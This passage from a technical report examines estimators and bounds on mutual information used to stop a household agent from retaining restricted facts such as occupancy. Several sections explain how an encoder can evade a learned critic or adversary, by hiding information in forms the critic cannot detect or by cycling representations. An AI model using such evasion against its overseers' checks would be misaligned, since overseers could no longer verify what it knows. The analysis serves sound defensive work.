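Simple averages now estimate both terms without bias, but the critic's scores must have the right overall level as well as the right differences between them. Suppose a crude critic gives 1 to pairs in which heating and occupancy agree and 0 to the rest. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is 0.280 nats and the NWJ estimate is 0.216. If the critic adds 1 to every score, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate does not change, but the NWJ estimate falls to 0.041. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proved that even with an ideal critic, the variance of both estimates can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

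InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. The designers take a batch of K true pairs. For each state, the critic scores all K values of F in the batch, one of which really belongs to that state. The estimate is

E[log (e^T(m,f) / average of e^T(m,f′) over the K values f′)].

The true pair's score appears in the numerator and, divided by K, in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 128, the estimate cannot exceed 7 bits, or about 4.85 nats. The gap between the estimate and the true mutual information comes partly from errors in the critic and partly from the size of the batch.

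The ceiling is harmless for occupancy, which carries at most 0.693 nats, but it matters for a secret like the 20-bit alarm code. The critic's estimate is about 7 bits whether the agent has memorised the whole code or forgotten half of it, because the ten remaining bits are nearly always enough to pick the right code out of 128. The penalty therefore puts almost no pressure on the encoder to forget that half. Raising the ceiling to 20 bits would take a batch of more than a million codes and more than a trillion scores, since the critic scores every state against every code.

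Poole and colleagues built a family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE, with a setting α that raises the ceiling to ln(K/α) but increases variance. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) reports the same trade-off in experiments with MINE and SMILE, Song and Ermon's variant that clips extreme scores. Neither had the ceiling, but their estimates varied more on finite data.

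The table compares the four methods on the thermostat, where the true value is 0.368 nats. The crude critic gives scores of 1 and 0. For Barber–Agakov, the table uses the predictor with the same odds instead. The last two columns show the average estimate when the critic is perfect but the batch is small.

| Method | Crude critic, unlimited data | Perfect critic, batch of 2 | Perfect critic, batch of 10 |
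|---|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov | 0.280 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| MINE (Donsker–Varadhan) | 0.280 | 0.623 | 0.404 |
| NWJ | 0.216 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| InfoNCE | 0.280 | 0.184 | 0.335 |

Barber–Agakov looks best for a restricted variable with a few known values, and it also suits the acquisition penalty. The three scoring methods are awkward for that penalty because shuffling F between houses measures the total information in a history, not what the latest observation adds. To measure what it adds, the designers would need to draw alternative values of F from the right probabilities given the same history, and knowing those probabilities amounts to already having the correct belief.

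Estimates can also break rules that real mutual information satisfies. Song and Ermon checked whether several estimators gave zero for independent variables, satisfied the data-processing inequality, and doubled when given two independent copies of the same problem. On images, none passed every test. An estimated I(m;F) could therefore exceed an estimated I(history;F), even though the agent computes m from its history.

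### Why lower bounds suit rewards and not penalties

Suppose the critic's estimate L is a lower bound on the true information I, so that the gap I − L is never negative. If the designers use L to reward the agent for what it knows about G, and training raises L from 0.1 to 0.3 nats, then the true information about G is at least 0.3 nats, even if the critic is poor and the gap is wide.

Suppose the penalty is a lower bound L on I, the information the agent has about F, and training reduces L from 0.3 nats to zero. This shows only that I is at least zero, which was already true before training. Since L equals I minus the gap between them, the encoder can lower L either by discarding information about F or by storing it in a form the critic does not detect. Both changes reduce the penalty by the same amount, and the gradient does not distinguish between them.

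For example, one of the smart lock's two files holds a random bit, and the other holds that bit XOR occupancy. Suppose the agent's internal state stores both bits, and the critic is a linear predictor, which can only add up weighted inputs. No weighting of the two bits predicts occupancy better than guessing, so the best linear predictor gives each value of F a probability of one half, and the estimate is exactly zero. But the state does determine whether anybody is at home, and a network with a small hidden layer would easily learn to predict it.

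Estimating F with a lower bound understates the penalty in the whole agent's objective, so the agent can score better than the true objective would allow. Doing the same for G is wasteful but safe, because it understates the reward. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with F in the theory of *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, which describes a music recommender at Spotify. They pair a lower bound on the useful information with an upper bound on the unwanted information, so the computed objective never exceeds the true one.

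### Training the critic and the encoder in turn

A critic that the designers train once and then leave alone soon becomes obsolete, because its estimates apply to the encoder it was trained on. A retention penalty therefore needs a loop:

1. Run the agent in simulated houses and record its internal states with the true values of F.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and update the critic so that its estimate rises.
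3. Hold the critic fixed and update the encoder so that the estimate falls.
4. Update the agent on its task and its curiosity reward, then start again.

The loop is easier to manage when designers want to maximise information, because both updates raise the same number. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) describes this version, in which the critic and then the encoder raise the Donsker–Varadhan bound, but reports that training can still be unstable and the representation can collapse. With a penalty, the critic raises the bound and the encoder lowers it, so each update partly undoes the other. Belghazi and colleagues nevertheless proposed MINE for minimising information too, and used it to train an information bottleneck.

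A common shortcut, gradient reversal, merges the second and third steps. A layer between the encoder and the critic passes the internal state forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ during the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. One pass then improves the critic and moves the encoder in the direction that makes the critic worse.

Fairness and privacy researchers had used the same loop for years, calling it adversarial training. They train a classifier, the adversary, to predict an attribute such as race or gender from a representation, and train the encoder to make the classifier fail. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021) explain in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* that the entropy of the attribute minus the adversary's cross-entropy is the Barber–Agakov bound, so adversarial removal already minimises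 a lower bound on mutual information. Results from adversarial removal are therefore direct evidence about how a learned retention penalty behaves.

Because cross-entropy has no maximum, the encoder can keep reducing the penalty after the estimate reaches zero by making the adversary confidently wrong. An adversary that gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61 nats, and for a balanced bit the estimate is −3.91. But if the adversary is consistently wrong, anyone can recover F by reversing its answers. As λ grows, the penalty can dominate training. In Colombo and colleagues' experiments on tweets, the model with an adversarial loss degenerated when λ was above 5. When the attribute was one of five restaurant categories, a λ of 0.01 was already too large. Cutting the penalty off at zero would remove the incentive to go below it, but would not narrow the gap.

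### What a fresh classifier recovers

The obvious test is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier on its output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their encoder read tweets and learned to predict whether the author had used a positive or a negative emoji. They tried to remove information about the author's race, using dialect as a proxy, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

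| Classifier predicting race from the encoder's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | 64.5% |
| The adversary itself, at the end of training | 49.0% |
| New classifier, encoder trained with the adversary | 56.0% |
| The same test on tweets not used in training | 59.7% |

A new classifier with exactly the same architecture as the adversary, trained and tested on the same tweets, predicted race clearly better than chance, even though the adversary's own accuracy was near 50%. For a balanced bit, 56% accuracy implies that the representation holds at least 0.010 bits of information, and 59.7% implies at least 0.027, compared with 0.061 for the encoder trained without an adversary. These amounts are small, so adversarial training did remove a good deal of what classifiers could find. Race was easier to recover when the main task was to predict whether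 a tweet mentioned another user, where the new classifier reached 63.1% and the adversary was again near 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to make the adversary stronger. When the main task was predicting emojis and the restricted variable was race, widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not reduce the leak. Tripling the adversary's weight raised the new classifier's accuracy to 60.2%, and at five times the weight the encoder no longer learned its main task. Using five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task. Some of these changes worked better for gender or age, and none was best in every case.

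The new classifier was no more capable than the adversary, so its advantage must have come from training on an encoder that had stopped changing. Suppose the energy agent's internal state is a single number, +1 when somebody is at home and −1 when nobody is. The critic learns that positive means occupied. The encoder then swaps the signs, which makes the critic wrong every time, and when the critic learns the new signs, the encoder swaps them back. Over many rounds the critic is right about half the time, even though the number always reveals occupancy exactly. Real encoders have many more dimensions and change more gradually, but the same cycle can keep the critic's accuracy near chance.

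Privacy research has found larger gaps. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retested six published methods that alter motion-sensor recordings to hide the wearer's gender and identity while preserving the activity, such as walking. On its scale, 0% means no better than always guessing the most common value, and 100% means as good as a classifier given the original recordings. For gender, the adversaries used in training scored 0% to 18%, while new classifiers trained on labelled recordings passed through the finished system scored 56% to 66%. For identity, the adversaries scored 0% to 7% and the new classifiers 31% to 50%.

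Chen and colleagues' test is fair even though they were promoting a rival method, because any attacker with access to the system and some labelled recordings could run it. Their method replaces each recording with one from a fixed set of 4,096. They calculate its training loss directly from the replacement probabilities, without an adversary. New classifiers scored 0% for both attributes on the same data, which supports the view that relying on a jointly trained critic caused much of the leak.

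Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the problem again in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained a network to estimate the age of mice from gene activity while trying to remove information about sex, tissue, measuring platform and source study. In each training step they updated the adversary five times, to keep it strong, then the encoder twice, and then the age predictor. The adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the attributes, but a logistic regression, a simple classifier, could still recover a considerable amount about them from the internal representation after training. Raising the adversary's weight reduced what the regression recovered in most cases, but not all.

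Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes may be correlated with age. Correlation with age would explain why the encoder kept some of the information, since removing it would have made the age estimates worse. But neither explanation accounts well for the adversary's failure to detect that information. The adversary had several layers, whereas logistic regression can only combine its inputs linearly, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main reason. A better explanation is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary was being trained.

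Designers should therefore never report the training critic's score as the amount of information an agent retains about F. They should freeze the agent, train several new critics of different kinds on fresh data, and report the highest estimate they can confirm on held-out examples. This estimate is still a lower bound, so a new critic that succeeds proves a leak, but if all of them fail, the designers know only that those critics found nothing with that much data.

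Felekis and colleagues made better use of a lower bound when they deployed their recommender, by using it to measure the ordinary model, trained without a penalty. They trained the recommender with gradient reversal on InfoNCE for convenience, but acknowledge that lowering this bound does not guarantee any fall in the true information. They therefore also tracked an upper-bound estimate, which training did not directly reduce. The lower bound showed the minimum unwanted information in the ordinary model, and the upper bound for the penalised model was no more than a fifth of that amount. If both bounds are valid, the penalty reduced the true information at least fivefold, even if the training critic missed some of it.

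## Upper bounds, and when they fail to be upper bounds

Suppose the penalty U can never be less than I, the true information the agent has about F. If training lowers U to 0.05 nats, then I is at most 0.05 nats, however the encoder achieved it. U can be wrong only by being too high. If it is far above I, the agent gives up permitted knowledge to avoid a leak that doesn't exist.

Unlike lower bounds, the usual upper bounds require the conditional distribution p(m|f), which gives the probability of each internal state m for each value f of the restricted variable. Designers seldom know this distribution for a neural agent, and many of the problems described below come from replacing it with a learned approximation.

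### Comparing the state with a reference

Mutual information is the average of log [p(m|f)/p(m)]. Even when p(m|f) is known, the overall distribution p(m) may be hard to compute, so replace it with any convenient distribution r(m), called the reference:

E[log p(m|f)/r(m)] = I(F;m) + D(p(m)‖r(m)).

The KL divergence on the right cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the true information for every choice of r. The bound is exact when r matches p(m).

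Suppose again that m stores the thermostat reading, so that p(m|f) is 0.9 when heating and occupancy agree and 0.1 when they disagree. The heating is on half the time. A reference that assigns probability 0.5 to each reading gives a bound of 0.368 nats, which is the true mutual information. A reference that assigns 0.8 to "on" gives 0.591. Designers of neural networks commonly use a standard normal distribution as the reference because the divergence then has a simple formula. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) tested this bound on Gaussian data in *CLUB*, but left it off the main graph because its error was so much larger than the other estimators'.

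A better reference is available from the training batch itself. For each house, average p(m|f) over the values of F in all the other houses in the batch, and use that average as r(m). The other houses were drawn independently, so their average is a legitimate reference for this one, and the result is an upper bound on average over batches. Poole and colleagues call it the leave-one-out bound. They also show that including the house itself in the average turns the same formula into a lower bound, which is InfoNCE with a perfect critic. The two together bracket the truth, here 0.368 nats:

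| Houses in the batch | Lower bound (house included) | Upper bound (house left out) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.879 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.408 |
| 100 | 0.365 | 0.371 |

The leave-one-out bound is unreliable when the state is very informative. If m stores occupancy exactly, p(m|f) is zero for every house with a different value of F. For a given house in a batch of ten, there is a 1 in 512 chance that none of the other nine has the same value of F, which makes the estimate infinite. Cheng and colleagues found the method accurate on simulated data but numerically unstable as a training penalty. In one test, which involved adapting an image classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, the training loss did not fall.

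### How loose a valid bound can be

CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, avoids taking the logarithm of an average. It subtracts the average log-probability of shuffled pairs from that of true pairs:

CLUB = E_true[log p(m|f)] − E_shuffled[log p(m|f)].

To see why this is an upper bound, subtract the mutual information, E_true[log p(m|f)] − E[log p(m)]. The difference is

E[log p(m)] − E_shuffled[log p(m|f)].

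For any m, p(m) is the average of p(m|f) over f, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The difference is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if m and F are independent.

The difference is also a KL divergence, from p(m|f) to p(m), averaged over f. Mutual information is the same average with the two distributions in the opposite order, so CLUB is the sum of the divergences in both directions. For the thermostat, these are the 0.531 and 0.737 bits from the first example of the two orders, which sum to 1.268 bits, or 0.879 nats. This exceeds the entropy of occupancy, 0.693 nats, which is the most information the agent could have about it.

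The same 0.879 appears in the table for a batch of two houses, because leave-one-out and CLUB are identical when there is only one other house to average over. Averaging over more houses can only lower the leave-one-out bound, so CLUB is the loosest member of that family when p(m|f) is known exactly. Its advantage is that it is easy to calculate and differentiate.

For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the true information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) and CLUB is ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

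| Correlation | True information, nats | CLUB, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0101 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 4.26 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 49 |

When the dependence is weak, the CLUB estimate is about twice the true mutual information, which is tolerable if the penalty has already removed most of the dependence. When the dependence is strong, the estimate is useless as a measurement. A designer who used it to set a budget would conclude that an agent with 2 nats of information about the restricted variables had 49.

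These formulas seem to conflict with one of Cheng and colleagues' own results. They tested several estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 nats, and reported that CLUB had the lowest bias. But when the true value is 10 nats, the formula gives a CLUB value of 34.4, a far larger error than InfoNCE's, which can be at most about 10 there. Cheng and colleagues had trained a small network to approximate the conditional distribution instead of using the true one, and the network's errors must have lowered the estimate towards the true value.

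### Learning the conditional distribution

The marginal probabilities cancel in CLUB, so designers can use p(f|m) in place of p(m|f) and get the same value. This is convenient, because the predictor q(f|m) that the Barber–Agakov bound uses is an approximation to p(f|m). Substituting it gives vCLUB, the variational version:

vCLUB = E_true[log q(f|m)] − E_shuffled[log q(f|m)].

Cheng and colleagues say that vCLUB "no longer guarantees" an upper bound. For example, let F be a fair bit and m an exact copy of it, so that their mutual information is 1 bit, and let the predictor give both values of F a probability of one half whatever m is. Every true pair and every shuffled pair then has the same log-probability, so vCLUB is zero, which is below the true mutual information. With the true conditional distribution, CLUB would be infinite.

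vCLUB can understate the information even when the predictor's guess is always right. If the predictor assigns probability c to the correct bit, vCLUB is ½ log₂[c/(1 − c)] bits, which reaches the true value of 1 bit only at c = 0.8. At c = 0.75, it is about 0.79 bits.

Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which the bound survives. Let q(m,f) be the joint distribution that combines the predictor with the true frequencies of the states, q(f|m) p(m). If

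D(p(m,f)‖q(m,f)) ≤ D(p(m)p(f)‖q(m,f)),

then I(F;m) ≤ vCLUB. In words, the learned joint distribution must be at least as close to the true one as to the one in which m and F are unrelated. Their proof shows that the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is exactly vCLUB minus the true information, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. That also makes it impossible to check without already knowing the true information.

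A corollary limits the damage. If the average KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to the learned one is at most ε, then vCLUB falls short of the truth by no more than ε. But ε is the same error that separates the Barber–Agakov bound from the truth, so the corollary promises only that vCLUB is at least as high as the lower bound from the same predictor. The exact relation is

vCLUB = Barber–Agakov bound + E[D(p(f)‖q(f|m))],

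where the last term measures how far the predictor's answers stray from the overall frequencies of F. The addition may or may not carry the estimate past the truth. For the thermostat, where the truth is 0.368 nats, the result depends on the probability that the predictor gives to the matching value of occupancy:

| Probability given to the matching value | Barber–Agakov | vCLUB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
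| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.368 | 0.879 |
| 0.99 | 0.224 | 1.838 |

An overconfident predictor raises vCLUB, and an underconfident one lowers it. If the predictor finds no dependence between what the agent learns and the restricted variable, the penalty is zero under either formula. vCLUB with a linear predictor therefore fails on the smart lock's two files, as the linear critic did.

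The other bounds fail in the same way. Cheng and colleagues prove that the fixed-reference bound with a learned p(m|f) remains valid if the learned distribution's error is no larger than the reference's error, and they give a similar condition for leave-one-out. Improving the reference therefore makes the condition harder to meet.

The defence is that a large enough network, trained on enough data, will make ε small. This is reasonable for a fixed encoder, but training updates the predictor and the encoder in turn, so the predictor can lag behind the encoder, as in adversarial training.

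vCLUB can nevertheless be a good training signal. Cheng and colleagues used several estimators to limit how much a classifier's internal representation retained of images of handwritten digits. CLUB with the true conditional distribution gave an error rate of 1.12%, and the best learned version gave 1.06%. They suggest that noise from the approximation helped the classifier generalise. The experiment measured classification errors and not the information left in the representation, so it supports vCLUB as a regulariser without testing it as a bound.

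Later papers differ in how they present the formula. *LEGO* (2025), which removes users' personal attributes from recommender systems, repeats the warning and the condition. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (2025) wrongly says that training the predictor by maximum likelihood ensures the bound. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li et al., 2025), whose corresponding author, Pengyu Cheng, was also first author of the CLUB paper, states the inequality for any learned distribution. Its appendix proves the inequality for the true conditional distribution, then substitutes the learned one on the grounds that this is a practical objective. The predictor that always answers 50:50 is a counterexample to the inequality as stated.

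Li and colleagues' application is close to a retention penalty. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and it tends to give higher scores to answers that are long, heavily formatted or flattering. Li and colleagues penalise the information that the reward model's hidden states carry about such attributes. By the data-processing inequality, the reward model's preferences cannot carry more information about length than its hidden states do. That bound is sound, but whether vCLUB is an upper bound on the information in the hidden states depends on the predictor.

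Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 improved the reward model's score on hard questions in the RM-Bench benchmark from 47.9 to 64.4, while its score on easy questions fell from 88.9 to 74.9. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of simple cues that often suffice on easy questions. These results are decent evidence that the model relied less on length, but they don't give an upper bound on how much information about length its hidden states still contain.

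### Adding known noise to the encoder

Designers can get a real guarantee by making part of the agent random in a way they control. Let the encoder compute a list of numbers e from the history, and let the agent keep only

m = e(history) + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with a covariance the designers chose. They still do not know p(m|f), because that depends on every history an occupied house might produce. But they know p(m|history) exactly. F influences m only through the history, so the data-processing inequality gives I(F;m) ≤ I(history;m), and any upper bound on the total information in the state is an upper bound on what it says about F.

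The total has a simple bound. It equals the entropy of m minus the entropy of the noise, and of all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Therefore

I(history;m) ≤ ½ log det(1 + Σₑ Σ_noise⁻¹),

where Σₑ is the covariance of the encoder's output before the noise, Σ_noise is the covariance of the noise and 1 is the identity matrix. *PAC Privacy* (2022) proves this for any deterministic computation followed by Gaussian noise. The computation can be a black box, so the designers never need to understand the encoder.

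Suppose the energy agent's encoder outputs +1 if the heating is on and −1 if it is off, and the noise has a variance of 1. The figures, in nats, are:

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Bound with a standard normal reference | 0.5 |
| Log-determinant bound | 0.347 |
| True information about the heating | 0.337 |
| Log-determinant bound times 0.64 | 0.222 |
| True information about occupancy | 0.195 |

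The factor of 0.64 comes from the sharper data-processing inequality, which applies to anything that depends on G alone. It tightens the bound considerably, but it is valid only if the designers are right that heating and occupancy agree nine times in ten, and if nothing else in the state depends on occupancy.

The noise is essential because, without it, a single number in the agent's state could encode the agent's whole history in its decimal places. *PAC Privacy* gives a similar example, in which a program publishes the average of a random subset of a collection of numbers. If every subset has a different average, the exact average identifies the subset, and it discloses more information as the collection grows.

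The log-determinant bound requires designers to know how much the encoder's output varies. *PAC Privacy* estimates this by running the computation on many simulated inputs, then adds enough noise to cover the error in the estimate. The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, provided that the output has a maximum length and the simulated inputs come from the right distribution. The paper contrasts this with neural estimates of mutual information, which come with no such confidence level. According to *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025), the procedure adds more noise in the directions in which the output varies most.

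The encoder's covariance changes during training, so the designers would have to repeat the estimate. A cruder bound avoids this. If they rescale any output longer than r to length r and add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the total information is at most r²/(2σ²) nats. This bound holds for every encoder and every distribution of histories, so training cannot make it fail. With σ equal to r, the state holds at most half a nat, however many numbers it contains.

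Such a bound limits guessing as well as information. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which applies the method to text generation, notes that one budget limits the success of every possible inference attack, and that calculating the limit requires knowing only how well the attacker could have guessed beforehand. For occupancy, a budget of 0.05 nats means that no observer of the state can guess right more than about 66% of the time. For the 20-bit alarm code, a budget of 0.2 bits keeps the chance of guessing the whole code below about 1.6%. The experiment that revealed the code 1% of the time also had 0.2 bits of mutual information, so it was close to the worst that this budget allows.

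The budget applies to one state. If somebody records a thousand successive states, each with its own noise and its own budget of 0.05 nats, the record may hold 50 nats, because averaging many noisy copies removes the noise. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) examines this problem for a system that answers repeated queries about the same secret. Under earlier theory, designers had to either add enough noise for the worst possible input or accept a bound that grew with the square of the number of answers. The paper's method recalibrates the noise at each step, so the bound grows linearly. An agent that keeps only its latest noisy state, and erases the others and its log, stays within the budget for a single state.

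### What it costs to limit everything

What the agent learns about the weather, electricity prices and the boiler's condition counts toward the bound on total information just as much as what it learns about who is at home. A bound on information about F is useful only if it is below H(F), which for occupancy is 0.693 nats, or one bit. To guarantee any ignorance of occupancy by limiting the total, designers must therefore restrict the agent's state to less than one bit of information about everything, which is hardly enough to manage a house.

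Tight budgets greatly reduce what the agent learns, even when the state contains only the heating. In the example with outputs of +1 and −1, a total budget of 0.05 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The agent then guesses the heating correctly 63% of the time, compared with 100% without noise. It gets 0.05 nats about the heating, whereas the best report in the privacy funnel would provide 0.094 nats under the same limit on information about occupancy. *PAC to the Future* (2026) gives a general rate at which the required noise scales as the budget to the power −½, so a budget a hundred times smaller needs ten times as much noise.

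Limiting the total information makes more sense when F is large. If the restricted variable is a detailed model of a person, with an entropy of thousands of bits, a state that holds 100 bits cannot contain much of it. Limiting one channel at a time also makes sense. Designers could add noise to what the agent retains from the camera and leave the thermostat and the price feed alone, as long as those sources carry little information about F.

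A subtraction can recover some of the loss. Because F affects the state only through the history,

I(F;m) = I(history;m) − I(history;m|F).

In the example with a noise variance of 1, the state carries 0.337 nats about the heating. Of these, 0.142 remain once occupancy is known, so the other 0.195 are about occupancy itself. An upper bound on this difference requires an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. Because the noise is known, designers can compute both without a learned network. Leave-one-out, applied to houses of every kind, gives the upper bound, and InfoNCE with the exact encoder probabilities, applied to groups of houses that share the same value of F, gives the lower bound. Permitted knowledge then no longer has to count as a leak. However, InfoNCE cannot exceed the logarithm of the group size, so subtracting all of a state's permitted knowledge would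 take groups of about e⁵⁰ houses if that knowledge came to 50 nats.

### Bounds from experimental design

For an acquisition penalty, designers sometimes know the conditional distribution p(o|f), the probability of each observation given the value of F. They know it if they have specified how a sensor responds to each value.

Nested Monte Carlo, a standard method in Bayesian experimental design, draws a value f of F from the agent's belief, simulates an observation o, and estimates p(o) by averaging p(o|f) over M further draws of F. It repeats this many times and averages log [p(o|f)/p(o)], using the original f in the numerator. As with MINE, taking the logarithm of a noisy average biases the estimate upward. With M = 9, the result for the thermostat is 0.408 nats, the same as leave-one-out with ten houses.

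The method converges slowly. *Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Kennamer, Walton and Ihler, 2022) gives an error that shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of samples, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many samples, compared with a hundred times as many for ordinary Monte Carlo. The paper also uses the matching lower bound, which includes the original draw in the average, to bracket the true value when it is unknown.

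Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, describe a faster version. A network q(f|o) proposes values of F that could plausibly have produced the observation, and the calculation corrects for the network's preferences:

E[log p(o|f₀) − log (average of p(fₗ) p(o|fₗ)/q(fₗ|o) over L proposals)].

Here f₀ is the value that produced o and each fₗ is a proposal. This is an upper bound for any network q. A poor q makes the estimate too high, and a perfect q makes it exact with a single proposal. vCLUB is not an upper bound for every network because it uses its learned network in place of the conditional distribution, whereas here q only generates the proposals.

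Foster and colleagues wanted to maximise information. The network had to lower the upper bound to make it more accurate, while the choice of experiment raised it, so they switched to lower bounds to avoid the conflict. With a penalty, the network and the agent can train on the same objective, because the agent also lowers the upper bound by choosing less revealing observations. Foster and colleagues also show that their lower bound remains valid when a learned approximation replaces p(o|f), but no such result holds for the upper bound.

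Most observations depend on other things besides F. Suppose a carbon dioxide meter's reading is the sum of three independent Gaussian quantities: the effect of the people in the house, which is F, with a variance of 1; the effect of ventilation, with a variance of 1; and sensor error, with a variance of 0.25. The reading carries ½ ln(2.25/0.25) = 1.10 nats about people and ventilation together, but only ½ ln(2.25/1.25) = 0.29 nats about people, because uncertainty about the ventilation acts as noise. A bound that accounts for this noise can be much lower than a bound on everything the reading reveals.

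Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, extend this kind of formula beyond Gaussian variables. Using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities, which relate a distribution's KL divergence from a Gaussian to how steeply its density varies, they prove that

I(F;o) ≤ ½ ln(det Σₒ / det Σ_N).

Σₒ is the covariance of the observations. Σ_N serves as the noise covariance, and its inverse must be at least the Fisher information of the observations given F. The Fisher information measures how sharply a density varies. For a Gaussian it equals the inverse of the covariance, and for any other distribution with the same covariance it is larger, which raises the bound. The formula is exact in linear models with Gaussian variables, such as the carbon dioxide meter. A companion inequality bounds how much a new observation adds to earlier ones, as a penalty at each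 step requires.

The theorem assumes smooth probability densities and observations with finite variance, so it suits quantities such as temperature better than a single bit such as occupancy. Σ_N also takes some work to calculate. Doumbouya and colleagues calculate it from the derivatives of the model linking the unknowns to the observations, and their result is guaranteed to be conservative, apart from sampling error. The more nonlinear the model, the less of the variation in irrelevant quantities this method counts as noise, and the closer the result comes to a bound on information about all the unknowns, including the irrelevant ones.

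In one test, the observations were noisy readings of a simulated flow, and the quantity of interest was a single number, the squared size of the flow's initial state. Even with a linear model of the flow, the derivative method counted only the sensor error as noise, so its upper bound for that number was the same as for all 200 numbers describing the initial state. A designer who used this bound to limit what an agent learns about one summary of a complicated system would be limiting what it learns about the whole system.

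Their alternative trains a neural network to remove the noise from the observations and calculates Σ_N from the network's errors. This gave much narrower intervals in strongly nonlinear problems. But an imperfect network makes Σ_N too large and the upper bound too low, so a penalty based on that bound could understate what the agent learns. Doumbouya and colleagues saw no such failures in their experiments, but say that this version is not certified unless the approximation error is negligible.

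### When the model is wrong

The bounds from experimental design all apply to information under a stated model. If heating and occupancy are unrelated in the agent's model, nested Monte Carlo estimates that the thermostat provides zero information about occupancy, and an exact penalty would also be zero.

Smaller mistakes can also make the bound fail. If the carbon dioxide meter's error variance is really 0.05 instead of 0.25, one reading carries 0.33 nats of information about the people in the house, above the supposed limit of 0.29. If the agent has already read the ventilation system's log, it can account for the ventilation, and the reading carries 0.80 nats. Designers can avoid the second mistake by recomputing the bound from the agent's history at each step, but they must include every observation that could help the agent interpret the next one.

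The known-noise bound with a maximum length r holds for every distribution of histories, so it does not depend on a model of the house. It does require that the noise stay on after training, although switching it off would usually improve the agent's performance, and that the agent have no other memory that bypasses the noise. Designers can check both conditions by inspecting the software, which is easier than checking a model of how people live.

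## How sample size limits any estimate

Most of the estimates described so far rely on samples, which are recorded houses where the designers know both the agent's internal state m and the true value of F. The number of samples limits what anyone can prove about the information in m, whatever network or formula they use. These limits work differently for large and small amounts of information, and a penalty pushes the agent towards small amounts.

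### A ceiling on what samples can prove

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every possible rule for turning N samples into a lower bound. Suppose the rule's answer is a correct lower bound at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. They proved that, for N of at least 50, the answer is then at most

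2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96, however large the true information is. With a million samples, ln N is 13.8 nats (about 20 bits) and the full limit is 32.6 nats. To prove reliably that an agent's state holds 100 bits about F, designers would need at least 90 trillion samples.

The proof relies on values too rare to appear twice. Suppose F is a long random code, the agent stores it exactly, and a million houses yield a million different codes. The codes would all differ if the supply were unlimited, but they would also all differ 98.5% of the time if there were only 34 trillion possible codes. With 34 trillion codes, the agent's state holds at most 31.2 nats of information about F, so a rule that gives more than 31.2 nats for the unlimited supply would usually overestimate for the smaller one.

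McAllester and Stratos also give a simpler argument for the KL divergence D(P‖Q), when P is known exactly but only N samples from Q are available. They compare Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, N draws from the mixture include none from P and so look exactly like draws from Q. A rule that overstates the divergence at most 1% of the time therefore reports more than ln N for Q at most 4% of the time.

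These results contradict a theorem in the paper that introduced MINE, according to which the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found a misapplied inequality in its proof. The corrected bound grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

The ceiling applies to rules that must work for every distribution. Designers who set F in a simulator can avoid it because they know H(F), so the Barber–Agakov bound requires them to estimate only the predictor's cross-entropy. The error in that estimate shrinks as 1/√N. Suppose F is a uniformly random 100-bit code, and a predictor reads it from m, giving the right code 99% probability and spreading the other 1% over all codes. With a thousand fresh samples, the designers can then prove with 99% confidence that the state holds at least 65 nats of information about F. Without knowing H(F), the most they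 could prove from a thousand samples is 18.8 nats.

When H(F) is unknown, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(F) and H(F|m) from cross-entropies and subtracting. On Gaussian data with a true mutual information of 106 nats and batches of 128, this method gave an estimate of 104 nats. The best critic-based estimate was 62 nats, and InfoNCE stopped at its ceiling of 4.85. But the subtraction gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, and they tuned every method against the true value, which designers of a penalty don't know.

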